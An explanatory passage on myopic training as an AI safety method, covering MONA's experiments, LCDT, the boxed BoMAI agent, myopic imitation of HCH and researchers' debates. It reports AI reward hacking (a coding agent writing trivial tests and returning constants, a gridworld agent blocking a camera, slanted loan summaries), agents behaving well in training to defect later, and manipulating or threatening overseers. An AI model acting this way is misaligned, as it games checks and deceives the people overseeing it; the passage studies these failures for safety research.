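Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, we draw arrows from each event to the events it influences. The agent has a control incentive over anything on a path of arrows from its action to something that action is trained to maximise.

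In ordinary training, an action influences the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode. The rewards from all those states count towards the action, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval count, so the agent has a control incentive only over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

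Approval is on that list, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. The theorem also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval, which the developers have to ensure.

A control incentive describes what training rewards, but a model may end up with goals that training did not reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a model could still hack its reward over several steps. The theorem also considers training one decision at a time. If developers trained 20 agents with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, they would add an outer loop like the one that led learners with γ = 0 to cooperate.

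### Tests the agent writes for itself

The researchers tried MONA on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. This setup represents a future in which people can't fully check an AI's work and rely on the AI for part of the evaluation.

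A separate, unchanging copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. Its instructions did not ask whether the tests covered the whole problem. Apart from some small terms for formatting, the total reward was

0.1 × test rating + share of tests passed − 0.002 × characters of code.

Ordinary training credited the test-writing step with this whole sum, while MONA credited it with only the test rating. Both methods used the same scores, so the comparison isolates the optimisation horizon. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. They also told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

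After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, although the ordinary agent already wrote narrower tests. After about 500, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test was a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. Eventually its program returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on thorough tests that neither agent had written.

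The reward formula shows why. Returning the list unsorted saves eight characters, which adds 0.016 to the reward. Test ratings have a weight of only 0.1, so the ordinary agent would accept a drop of up to 0.16 in its rating for that gain. Passing one more test out of ten adds as much reward as a perfect rating. The MONA agent can't make these trades, because nothing about the program affects its reward for writing tests.

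That still doesn't explain why the model wrote good tests, since ten copies of one correct test should also get full marks. Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's lead authors, in a podcast interview in June 2025. Lindner thought that the rater probably favoured varied tests despite its instructions, and that the model had no initial tendency to write trivial ones. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. So MONA removed the pressure towards bad tests, but the good tests apparently depended on the rater's preference for variety and the model's initial tendencies.

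In an experiment on loan applications, ordinary training likewise taught a model to get around a restriction by coordinating its two steps, but training with MONA did not. An experiment with competing bidders was inconclusive because ordinary training never converged on the collusion the researchers expected. Lindner told Filan that nobody would really train a coding agent this way and the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations.

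### Blocking the camera

To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera points along the bottom row at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

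The agent can cheat by pushing a box into the camera's line of sight and then getting both boxes into the hole. The second box adds as much reward as 100 steps take away, so an agent that counts every reward and has time to finish always gets more reward by cheating.

The researchers calculated the best policy under an ideal reward that subtracts a point for every box after the first, and used its value function as the approval. An overseer who would push in only one box gains nothing from a blocked camera, so blocking it earns no extra approval. They then varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). At a horizon of M, the agent adds up the rewards of the next M steps and the approval for what follows.

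With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed one box in. As the horizon grew, the agent began to cheat, first from positions where cheating took the fewest steps.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval values. With a lot of noise, the agent often failed at the task with a one-step horizon and needed a longer one to compensate. But the noise barely changed the horizon at which cheating began, because blocking the camera still took as long to increase the agent's reward. The range of safe horizons narrowed but did not disappear. Lindner gave Filan the example of a range from 5 to 15 steps, and said that noise did much less damage than he had expected.

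Random noise is a mild form of error because it doesn't favour any particular mistake. An overseer with a consistent blind spot might approve the same harmful step every time. Lindner agreed that systematic errors could cause more trouble. He expects them to favour cheating only rarely, but the experiment didn't test this.

In the variation with no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task but cheated less than it did with very noisy approval. The safe range grew when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. This result is of limited use to real developers, because they won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

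The researchers also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while the MONA version learned to push in one box. They then started from a network that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating away in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. Since that network already knew how to cheat, MONA can't have worked only by steering its exploration away from the hack.

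### Hacks within a step, and longer horizons

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming agent occasionally wrote a program that recognised each of its ten test inputs and returned the expected answer, although the penalty for long programs discouraged this. A chatbot can also tell users what they want to hear in a single step. Lindner pointed out to Filan that ordinary training on human feedback is already much like MONA, because it usually rewards one response at a time.

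What MONA can prevent therefore depends on how much a step includes. If the programming agent had submitted its tests and program as one action, MONA would have been the same as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because there are fewer ways to cheat and the agent has less chance to reach situations the overseer doesn't understand. Lindner suggests judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

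Lengthening the horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunities to cheat, but neither effect is guaranteed. Suppose an agent's first action commits it to one of two paths, with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower:

| Optimisation horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
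| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The agent that looks one step ahead gets the best result by luck, and an agent that looks two steps ahead does worse. An agent could also find a long hack by chance. If the first half earns reward for some other reason, the agent may complete that half and then be close enough to the payoff to learn the rest. A horizon of M steps therefore doesn't rule out every hack longer than M steps.

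When M is more than 1, rewards just beyond the current action's horizon indirectly affect its value, because they influence the agent's next action, which is also trained to look M steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues expect such effects to be fairly harmless, but Lindner told Filan that the team found no assumptions they were happy with that would give MONA a strong guarantee.

### When approval depends on outcomes

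An overseer could judge actions more accurately by finding out what they lead to. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
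| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

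The programming experiment used the second method. The researchers returned to the loan task to test the use of outcomes. After the agent summarised an application, a frozen copy of the model read the summary and decided on the loan. The approval the agent received depended on whether that decision was correct according to biased records. The agent was still trained only one step at a time and couldn't coordinate with its own later behaviour, but the hacking came back. The agent learned to write more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, and the frozen model rejected those applicants.

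In terms of the theorem, the simulation added a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval. An overseer who asked only whether the summary looked sensible would have had no reason to prefer the slanted version.

Filan described the dangerous case as a middle level of knowledge, where the overseer can tell that an action will lead to an apparently good result but not that the route to it is harmful. For example, an agent might propose setting up a company to pursue some objective, and the overseer may reasonably predict that the company will succeed without being able to predict what it will do. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve of the first step towards it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it will disapprove.

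Lindner thought this middle level was less likely than either extreme, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. A trader only needs to predict the final score and has no reason to explain where it comes from.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Many of these issues came up in a 2020 exchange between Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author. They agreed that training an agent myopically wouldn't necessarily make its reasoning myopic, but disagreed about whether myopic training was worth its drawbacks.

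Ngo mainly objected that the overseer has to predict everything the agent might usefully do. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can withhold the reward until the reply shows whether the email was a good idea. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately. AlphaGo's programmers only needed to recognise a won game, and Ngo thought the program would have taken years or decades longer if they had first had to understand the merit of each move.

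Shah granted that this would be a serious handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But he argued that someone has to predict how an action will turn out, because nobody can wait 100 years to see, and that the predictor shouldn't be an agent whose idea of a good outcome we can't trust. Ngo accepted this for plans that last decades. But he expected most consequences to appear much sooner, and thought developers could also reward a deployed agent for what it had done a week or a month before.

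Shah's answer relied on an overseer more capable than the agent, such as a person working with many AI assistants. He conceded that if the agent were more capable than its overseer, myopic training might be no better than ordinary reinforcement learning at producing the right behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues are more hopeful about that case, because recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of one.

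Ngo also denied that approval is inherently safer than reward, because we can convert any approval function M into a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × the largest M(s′, a′).

When γ is 0.9, the forecasts for the seed are 8.1 for planting, 9 for the first watering and 10 for the second. The formula gives rewards of 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for planting, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the first watering and 10 for the second, which are the coins we started with. An agent that maximises coins over the whole task and an agent that maximises approval at each step will both plant the seed.

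Shah saw no point in the conversion, since it makes the agent repeat the overseer's work of deciding which actions deserve credit. His main argument was that small errors in a reward can lead to disaster, while small errors in approval probably won't. He cited a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points, which a person watching would not have approved of.

Suppose, for example, that a bug in the seed-holder's rewards gives 100 points in a state ten steps away. With γ at 0.9, heading there is worth about 35 points now, far more than planting, so ordinary training would teach the agent to head for that state from many steps away. If the bug instead adds 100 points of approval to one action in that state, it affects only the choice made there. The steps leading to that state gain nothing unless the overseer also approves of them. Ngo accepted much the same point about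 agents that interfere with their feedback, but doubted that an agent would discover such interference by accident during training.

This protection is weaker when the overseer's understanding is wrong. In Ngo's example, an overseer approves of whatever seems likely to gather the most berries. Money and influence help with gathering berries, so the overseer will approve of acquiring them too. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove if the agent tried to take over the world for berries. Ngo answered this kind of argument by saying that an overseer who notices the problem could penalise it just as well with a negative reward.

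The programming experiment supports Shah but doesn't settle the dispute. The same scores led to hacking under ordinary training but not under MONA. However, ordinary training added the scores together, whereas Ngo's formula would have subtracted the value of what the tests made possible. That would have cancelled the benefit of writing easy tests.

### Can a predicted plan manipulate the overseer?

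Ngo thought that an overseer good enough to train a capable agent would also be open to manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, finds the predicted propaganda persuasive and approves. Ngo argued that an overseer who couldn't predict the book in enough detail to be persuaded also couldn't supervise the building of a rocket, where the value of a bolt depends on exactly where it will go months later.

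When Filan raised this example, Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn the highest approval, but doubted that training would find it, because the agent would already have to be planning to manipulate its overseer. Filan replied with an agent that designs chemicals and accidentally makes one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees feeling pleased and giving a good rating, and so gives a good rating now. Each slightly stronger chemical would then get a slightly better rating, without any planning by the agent. Lindner didn't object to the logic, but thought it unlikely that a harmful first step would often look good to the overseer.

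Shah had suggested that the overseer could watch the agent's whole run and then rate each action separately. Training would still credit each action only with its own rating. Ngo called this *semi-myopia* and argued that it gives up the protection against manipulation. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final state is wonderful, the overseer will approve of every action in the series, just as ordinary training would reinforce them all. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of steps shouldn't let the run go on that long before rating it.

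The later loan experiment supports Ngo on this point. Basing approval on the simulated outcome brought the hacking back, even though the optimisation horizon was still one step. MONA rules out semi-myopia by requiring that approval not depend on observed consequences.

### Feedback given too early

*RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) recommends almost the opposite. It attributes some of the harm done by training on human feedback to people rating the AI's advice before they know how it turned out. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly assures a customer that a camera is waterproof. The customer gives the chatbot a good rating immediately, but would give it a bad one after taking the camera swimming. The proposed remedy is *hindsight feedback*, in which people see a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

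According to Farquhar and colleagues, hindsight feedback treats a single-step hack but can cause multi-step ones. Hindsight helps when the agent can distort the overseer's expectations more easily than the results, and foresight is better in the reverse case. In the shop, the lie works because the customer's prediction is easy to influence, and seeing the ruined camera corrects that prediction. In the programming task, the outcome is a program that passes all its tests, but the agent has already made that outcome meaningless, so seeing it would only make the overseer's judgement worse.

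For future systems with superhuman abilities, Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to rely on the overseer's foresight and to deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for evaluating each answer.

### What the overseer can't recognise

An agent that depends on approval won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder but was excellent. They say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to obtain with MONA. Partly because of this limitation, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still hope to detect and correct reward hacking.

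Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted the example. Lee thought hard about the move and the commentators didn't dismiss it, so a panel of experts might have given it a reasonable rating. Some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced would be harder to judge, because they look bad until someone plays out the next ten moves or so. Lindner expects a good overseer to get an agent well beyond human ability even without such discoveries. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent, although he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

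Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance directly. Researchers could train a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as approval, and see how much better than the amateur it becomes.

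## Can a system be made indifferent to later steps and still be useful?

Approval and MONA change the feedback an agent receives, but a model trained that way could still come to care about later steps. Some researchers have instead tried to specify an agent that has no reason to care about them, and have put off working out how to train one. They have to choose what the agent should ignore so that it is still useful.

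### Ignoring one's influence on other agents

A *decision theory* is a rule for choosing actions given what an agent believes and wants. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent predicts the result of each action from a model of causes and effects, then takes the action with the best expected result. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a variant called Lonely CDT (LCDT).

An LCDT agent's model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which some points are agents' decisions. Before choosing, the agent traces every path from its current decision to any other agent's decision and cuts the last arrow. It treats its own later decisions as another agent's. It gives each decision it has cut off this way a fixed probability that doesn't depend on what it does now. The cuts apply only while it is choosing, so it can still learn an accurate model of how people respond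 to it.

This should remove the motive for deception, because deceiving people means changing what they will decide. In one of the post's test problems, an agent earns points by making the same choice as a person. Suppose each of the first three rounds is worth 1 point and the fourth is worth 10. The agent knows the person's first three choices. If it gets all three wrong, the person will copy its fourth choice. Otherwise, the person's fourth choice is random. Matching the person from the start earns 3 + 5 = 8 points on average, while failing three times on purpose earns 10, so a CDT agent fails on purpose. An LCDT agent believes its early choices can't affect the person, so it matches the person in the first three rounds.

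Another test has an agent that can't tell whether it is in training. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the run. Cooperating takes it on to deployment, where defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns nothing. If the agent cooperates with probability c, it expects

(1 − c) + 4c(1 − c)

points, which is highest when c is 3/8. An agent that chose its policy in advance would thus sometimes behave well in training to get the chance to defect later. An LCDT agent always defects, because it thinks its choice makes no difference in training and knows that defecting is better in deployment. This is what the designers want, since an agent that always defects is easy to catch in training.

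The drawback is that an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it expects the request to have no effect. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* points out that if a person provides the agent's reward, the agent will be indifferent between all its actions. A reward from a sensor would still work. Relaxing the rule doesn't help much, because an agent that sees past just one other decision will fail on purpose in the matching game.

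The protection also depends on the LCDT agent labelling people as agents. If it models a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of them labelled as an agent, it does not cut the causal links from its decision to that person, and it has the usual reasons to deceive them. The post suggests that large language models may already have a usable concept of an agent, or that an LCDT agent could learn people's habit of seeing agents almost everywhere.

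LCDT doesn't rule out long plans. Suppose an LCDT agent holds the seed, values coins equally whenever they arrive, and assigns a fixed probability p to watering at each of the next two steps. Planting is then worth 10p² coins, so the agent plants if p is above about 0.32. The post gives a similar example, in which an agent starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue.

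However, p can't depend on whether the agent plants now. If the agent has nearly always sold its seeds, it might set p close to zero and sell again, even though it would water a plant if it had one. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* leaves open how the agent should calculate p, although any plan that relies on the agent's later steps depends on p.

### A reward that ends when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter) proposes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0.

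BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can plan within the episode, but it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward, so power outside the room is useless to it. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that agents with almost any goal are likely to seek power because power helps them achieve it.

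The agent has to learn how its environment works. It considers an enormous set of possible models of the world, and at the start of each episode it plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, with a probability proportional to how much the agent expects to learn. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the amount it can learn is limited, and the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities it considers.

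The safety result requires both the sealed room and an agent that believes outside events can't affect its reward. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all its experience. But an agent with the stored-number belief could expect more reward from tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that would alter the memory.

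To discourage such beliefs, the designers give each model an initial weight proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to simulate events during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, ten extra units of memory make a model 1,024 times less likely at the start. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can save memory, so it gets an advantage.

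The theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. In a harmless model, the agent's actions can't affect the current episode's rewards through the outside world. The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model without this property uses more memory than the true model.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe this as an assumption that they probe empirically. The original paper found that, among learning programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This makes it plausible that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it does not come close to showing that every dangerous model is larger than the true one.

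The guarantee also gives no limit on how many episodes the agent needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it understood the outside world well enough to make plans there. Nobody can run the algorithm as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can later build the same features into practical systems.

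Even an unambitious agent might give bad advice. BoMAI tries to produce answers that convince the operator, and correctness helps only if the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when an answer turns out to be wrong, the operator could return with a better understanding of the problem and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. The agent might also threaten to harm the outside world unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. That defence works only if the operator knows about it and isn't already carrying out part of the agent's plan unknowingly.

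### Copying someone who looks ahead

A *myopic imitator* tries to match its present action to what some chosen person or process would do in its place, without considering how well it will match later. As Xu and Hubinger put it, such an agent never imitates badly now to make imitation easier later. Its actions can still serve long-term goals if the person it copies plans ahead.

The most ambitious target in this literature is Paul Christiano's *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. If each person consults two others, and this continues for ten levels below the first person, the answer draws on 2,047 people. Nobody could run this directly, so a model would have to predict the answer using a method that takes less work.

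LCDT is partly meant for this use. Suppose an imitator contains a model of HCH and can modify itself. A CDT agent might alter the model to always give the same answer, which would be easier to match. An LCDT agent has no incentive to do this, because it assumes that changing itself won't affect any later decision, including those of the simulated people.

A system that imitates a target inherits the target's faults and may add its own. Xu and Hubinger accept that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. A myopic agent might also act non-myopically because of the kinds of reasoning that lead an agent in *Open Problems with Myopia* to refuse to press the button.

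### Does the foresight disappear or only move?

Commenters on Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) argued at length about whether copying foresight makes it any safer. "Prosaic" means using roughly today's machine-learning methods. Hubinger wrote the post in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was very pessimistic about such methods.

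Hubinger's plan begins with finding a simple class of agents that can do everything we might want from an advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive us. His best guess was myopic agents. Developers would then need tools to check that a model belongs to this class, both early in training, before it could deceive anyone, and throughout the rest of training. If this worked, ordinary testing would be enough to find the remaining problems, because the model wouldn't be behaving well just to pass the tests.

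Hubinger thought that building the tools would be the hardest part, but Yudkowsky thought almost all the difficulty lay in the first step. If we want the AI to design a nanotechnology system that does something useful over hours or days, the design has to take distant consequences into account. Yudkowsky argued that it doesn't matter whether the parts that produce the design are myopic. A computer can plan even though its transistors have no models of the future.

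A commenter called TekhneMakre proposed a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the description. Under this law, if an AI's plans reliably achieve chosen results far in the future, the AI must have reasoned about those results. Alex Turner later gave an argument for it. Suppose you want to be sure of reaching a shop, and one of two roads may be closed. Your plan has to lead to different actions depending on which road is closed. A complicated plan faces many such obstacles, so anything that carries it out reliably has to respond to all of them.

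Hubinger accepted all this but thought it missed his point. He was proposing a single powerful optimiser, not a far-sighted system built out of short-sighted parts, and the recursion in HCH would be "only in the objective, not in the model itself". The optimiser could reason as far ahead as it needed to work out HCH's answer, and he agreed that a competitive one would have to understand long-term reasoning fully. It would be myopic in the sense that its only objective would be to produce the action matching that answer.

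Yudkowsky asked what would stop such an agent from acquiring more computing power to imitate HCH better. Hubinger answered that its objective would concern its own actions rather than the state of the world, and he cited a proof by Turner that the general tendency to seek power disappears for objectives of this kind. Acquiring a computer is itself an action, so if HCH wouldn't acquire one, an agent that does is imitating HCH less well at that step. Hubinger acknowledged that this wasn't quite enough and that the agent would also need a suitable decision theory. He offered LCDT as proof that one exists, though he expected the final solution to look different because LCDT needs a built-in concept of an agent.

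Joe Collman doubted even the proof of concept. To imitate HCH, an LCDT agent would have to simulate people, who are agents, while assuming that nothing it did to the rest of the simulation could affect them. Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

Other commenters asked what had been gained. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expected Yudkowsky to reply that the foresight was now in HCH, which would therefore be either dangerous or, more likely, not capable enough. The commenter dxu, also trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, argued that an accurate copy of a target that sometimes deceives people will deceive them too, and that a copy too inaccurate to deceive has probably also lost the ability to plan, because deception and planning depend on the same kind of reasoning.

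Hubinger proposed copying a target that wouldn't deceive anyone, namely HCH. The copy would be useful because HCH itself is too inefficient to run, and the myopic goal would keep the copying from introducing new deception. He conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough and that developers would need a more powerful objective. One candidate was to output the hypothesis best supported by the data combined with HCH's initial judgement of each hypothesis.

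Yudkowsky mainly worried that real copies would be imperfect, and that using enough of them to do an enormous amount of work would be fatal. If each of the 2,047 people in the HCH example has an independent 99.9% chance of being copied without a mistake, the chance of no mistakes is about 13%. Most mistakes might be harmless, and the copies could catch some, but they could also pass mistakes on. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaved like a trustworthy person would be unsafe to scale up. He wanted one whose actual objective was to imitate the person, so his plan relies on checking the model's internal workings.

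### Copying a gardener

Suppose a gardener plants a seed whenever the harvest, after all the watering, will be worth more than what the seed would sell for. An imitator earns 1 point each time it makes the same choice as the gardener. If new kinds of seed keep arriving, the imitator has to do roughly the gardener's calculation, like the agent that predicts its overseer's verdicts. The imitator must then also have the information that planting is worthwhile, so copying hasn't removed any foresight.

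The conservation law is most convincing for new situations, where no old habit gives the right answer. As we saw with the gardeners' diaries, a generator can plant out of habit without representing the harvest. In that case, the people who wrote the diaries had already done the reasoning.

But planting is a sacrifice only if we count coins, because it gives up 1 coin now for 10 later. In the imitator's own points, planting earns 1 immediately and selling earns 0. The imitator's behaviour is long-horizon by the gardener's standard, even though it never accepts a worse score for itself.

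Suppose the gardener is certain to plant today, and the imitator predicts later choices correctly 80% of the time. If the imitator sells today's seed, the gardener will give up and sell the next ten, so the imitator will predict all ten correctly. An imitator that counts all its points loses 1 today and gains 2 later on average, so it sells. A myopic imitator plants, even though it may understand that selling would earn it more points later. Hubinger is therefore right that a model can contain far-sighted reasoning without using it for its own future benefit.

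| Design | What has to represent the harvest | What the agent pursues |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT agent with a seed | The agent's own model | Coins, with its later waterings taken as fixed |
| Boxed agent advising on a seed | The operator, and the agent's predictions of the operator | Reward before the door opens |
| Myopic imitator | The gardener, and the agent's predictions of the gardener | A match with the present choice |

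The boxed agent can't water anything, so it can only advise the operator to plant the seed. The operator has to reward that advice before there is a harvest, as an overseer does in MONA.

The example doesn't show which goal training would produce. TekhneMakre argued that a model able to reason about distant consequences will, by strong default, come to pursue some of them. Hubinger agreed that this would happen "by default but not by necessity". Richard Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan for them anyway. Hubinger agreed that it probably would if developers only trained it on imitation, and he relied on the later steps of his plan to prevent this.

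A seed that the gardener undervalues would help to tell the two goals apart. An imitator that knows about the gardener's mistake sells the seed, as the gardener would, while a model that has adopted the gardener's goal plants it, unless it recognises the test and hides its goal.

### What indifference would cost

These designs have to compete with agents that work for long periods. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, calls plans lasting minutes, hours or days a "defining capability" of such systems. A coding agent that works for several hours might write notes for itself, start tests to check later, and ask the user questions. An LCDT agent would expect none of this to change what it or the user decides next, so it would have little reason to do any of it. The boxed agent could work for hours within one episode, but only without access to the internet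 or anything else outside the room.

A good myopic imitator could do all these things if its target would. However, it couldn't discover strategies that the target wouldn't use, unless developers replaced imitation with a stronger objective. With imitation alone, its usefulness depends on how capable a target developers can find and how accurately it can copy that target.

Quintin Pope, commenting on Hubinger's post, thought developers wouldn't accept much loss of performance. He said that labs had adopted the current way of training language models because it gave the best results, and that few would follow a leading lab to a method that did worse. Hubinger replied that developers also count alignment among the results they want from a practical system. Pope thought that, across a wide range of abilities, they would still prefer a little more capability to a little more alignment. Neither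 had a figure for how much performance would be lost by making a system myopic.

To measure how much usefulness a system loses when it is indifferent to later steps, researchers would have to keep the task the same and limit only the agent's horizon. The 50-day version of CEO-BENCH doesn't do this, because Chen and colleagues shortened the company's life along with the period over which the agents had to maximise cash. The grid experiment with MONA did vary the horizon on a fixed task, but in a world of about sixteen squares. METR's time horizon wouldn't provide the measurement either, because it doesn't measure planning depth.

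The safeguards described in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* restrict how an agent pursues its long-term goals but leave those goals in place. They include checkpoints, limits on the total risk an agent may take, and replanning after every few steps. Replanning keeps an agent from following an outdated plan for long, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to what happens later. According to the survey, these measures also require extra monitoring, which may conflict with the need for speed and efficiency.

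*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training chatbots on immediate ratings favours instant gratification over people's long-term welfare, including their ability to think for themselves and their relationships with others. It calls for training that accounts for these slower effects. This need not give the chatbot long-term goals of its own. As in MONA, the raters could supply the foresight, although they would have to predict effects that may take months to appear.
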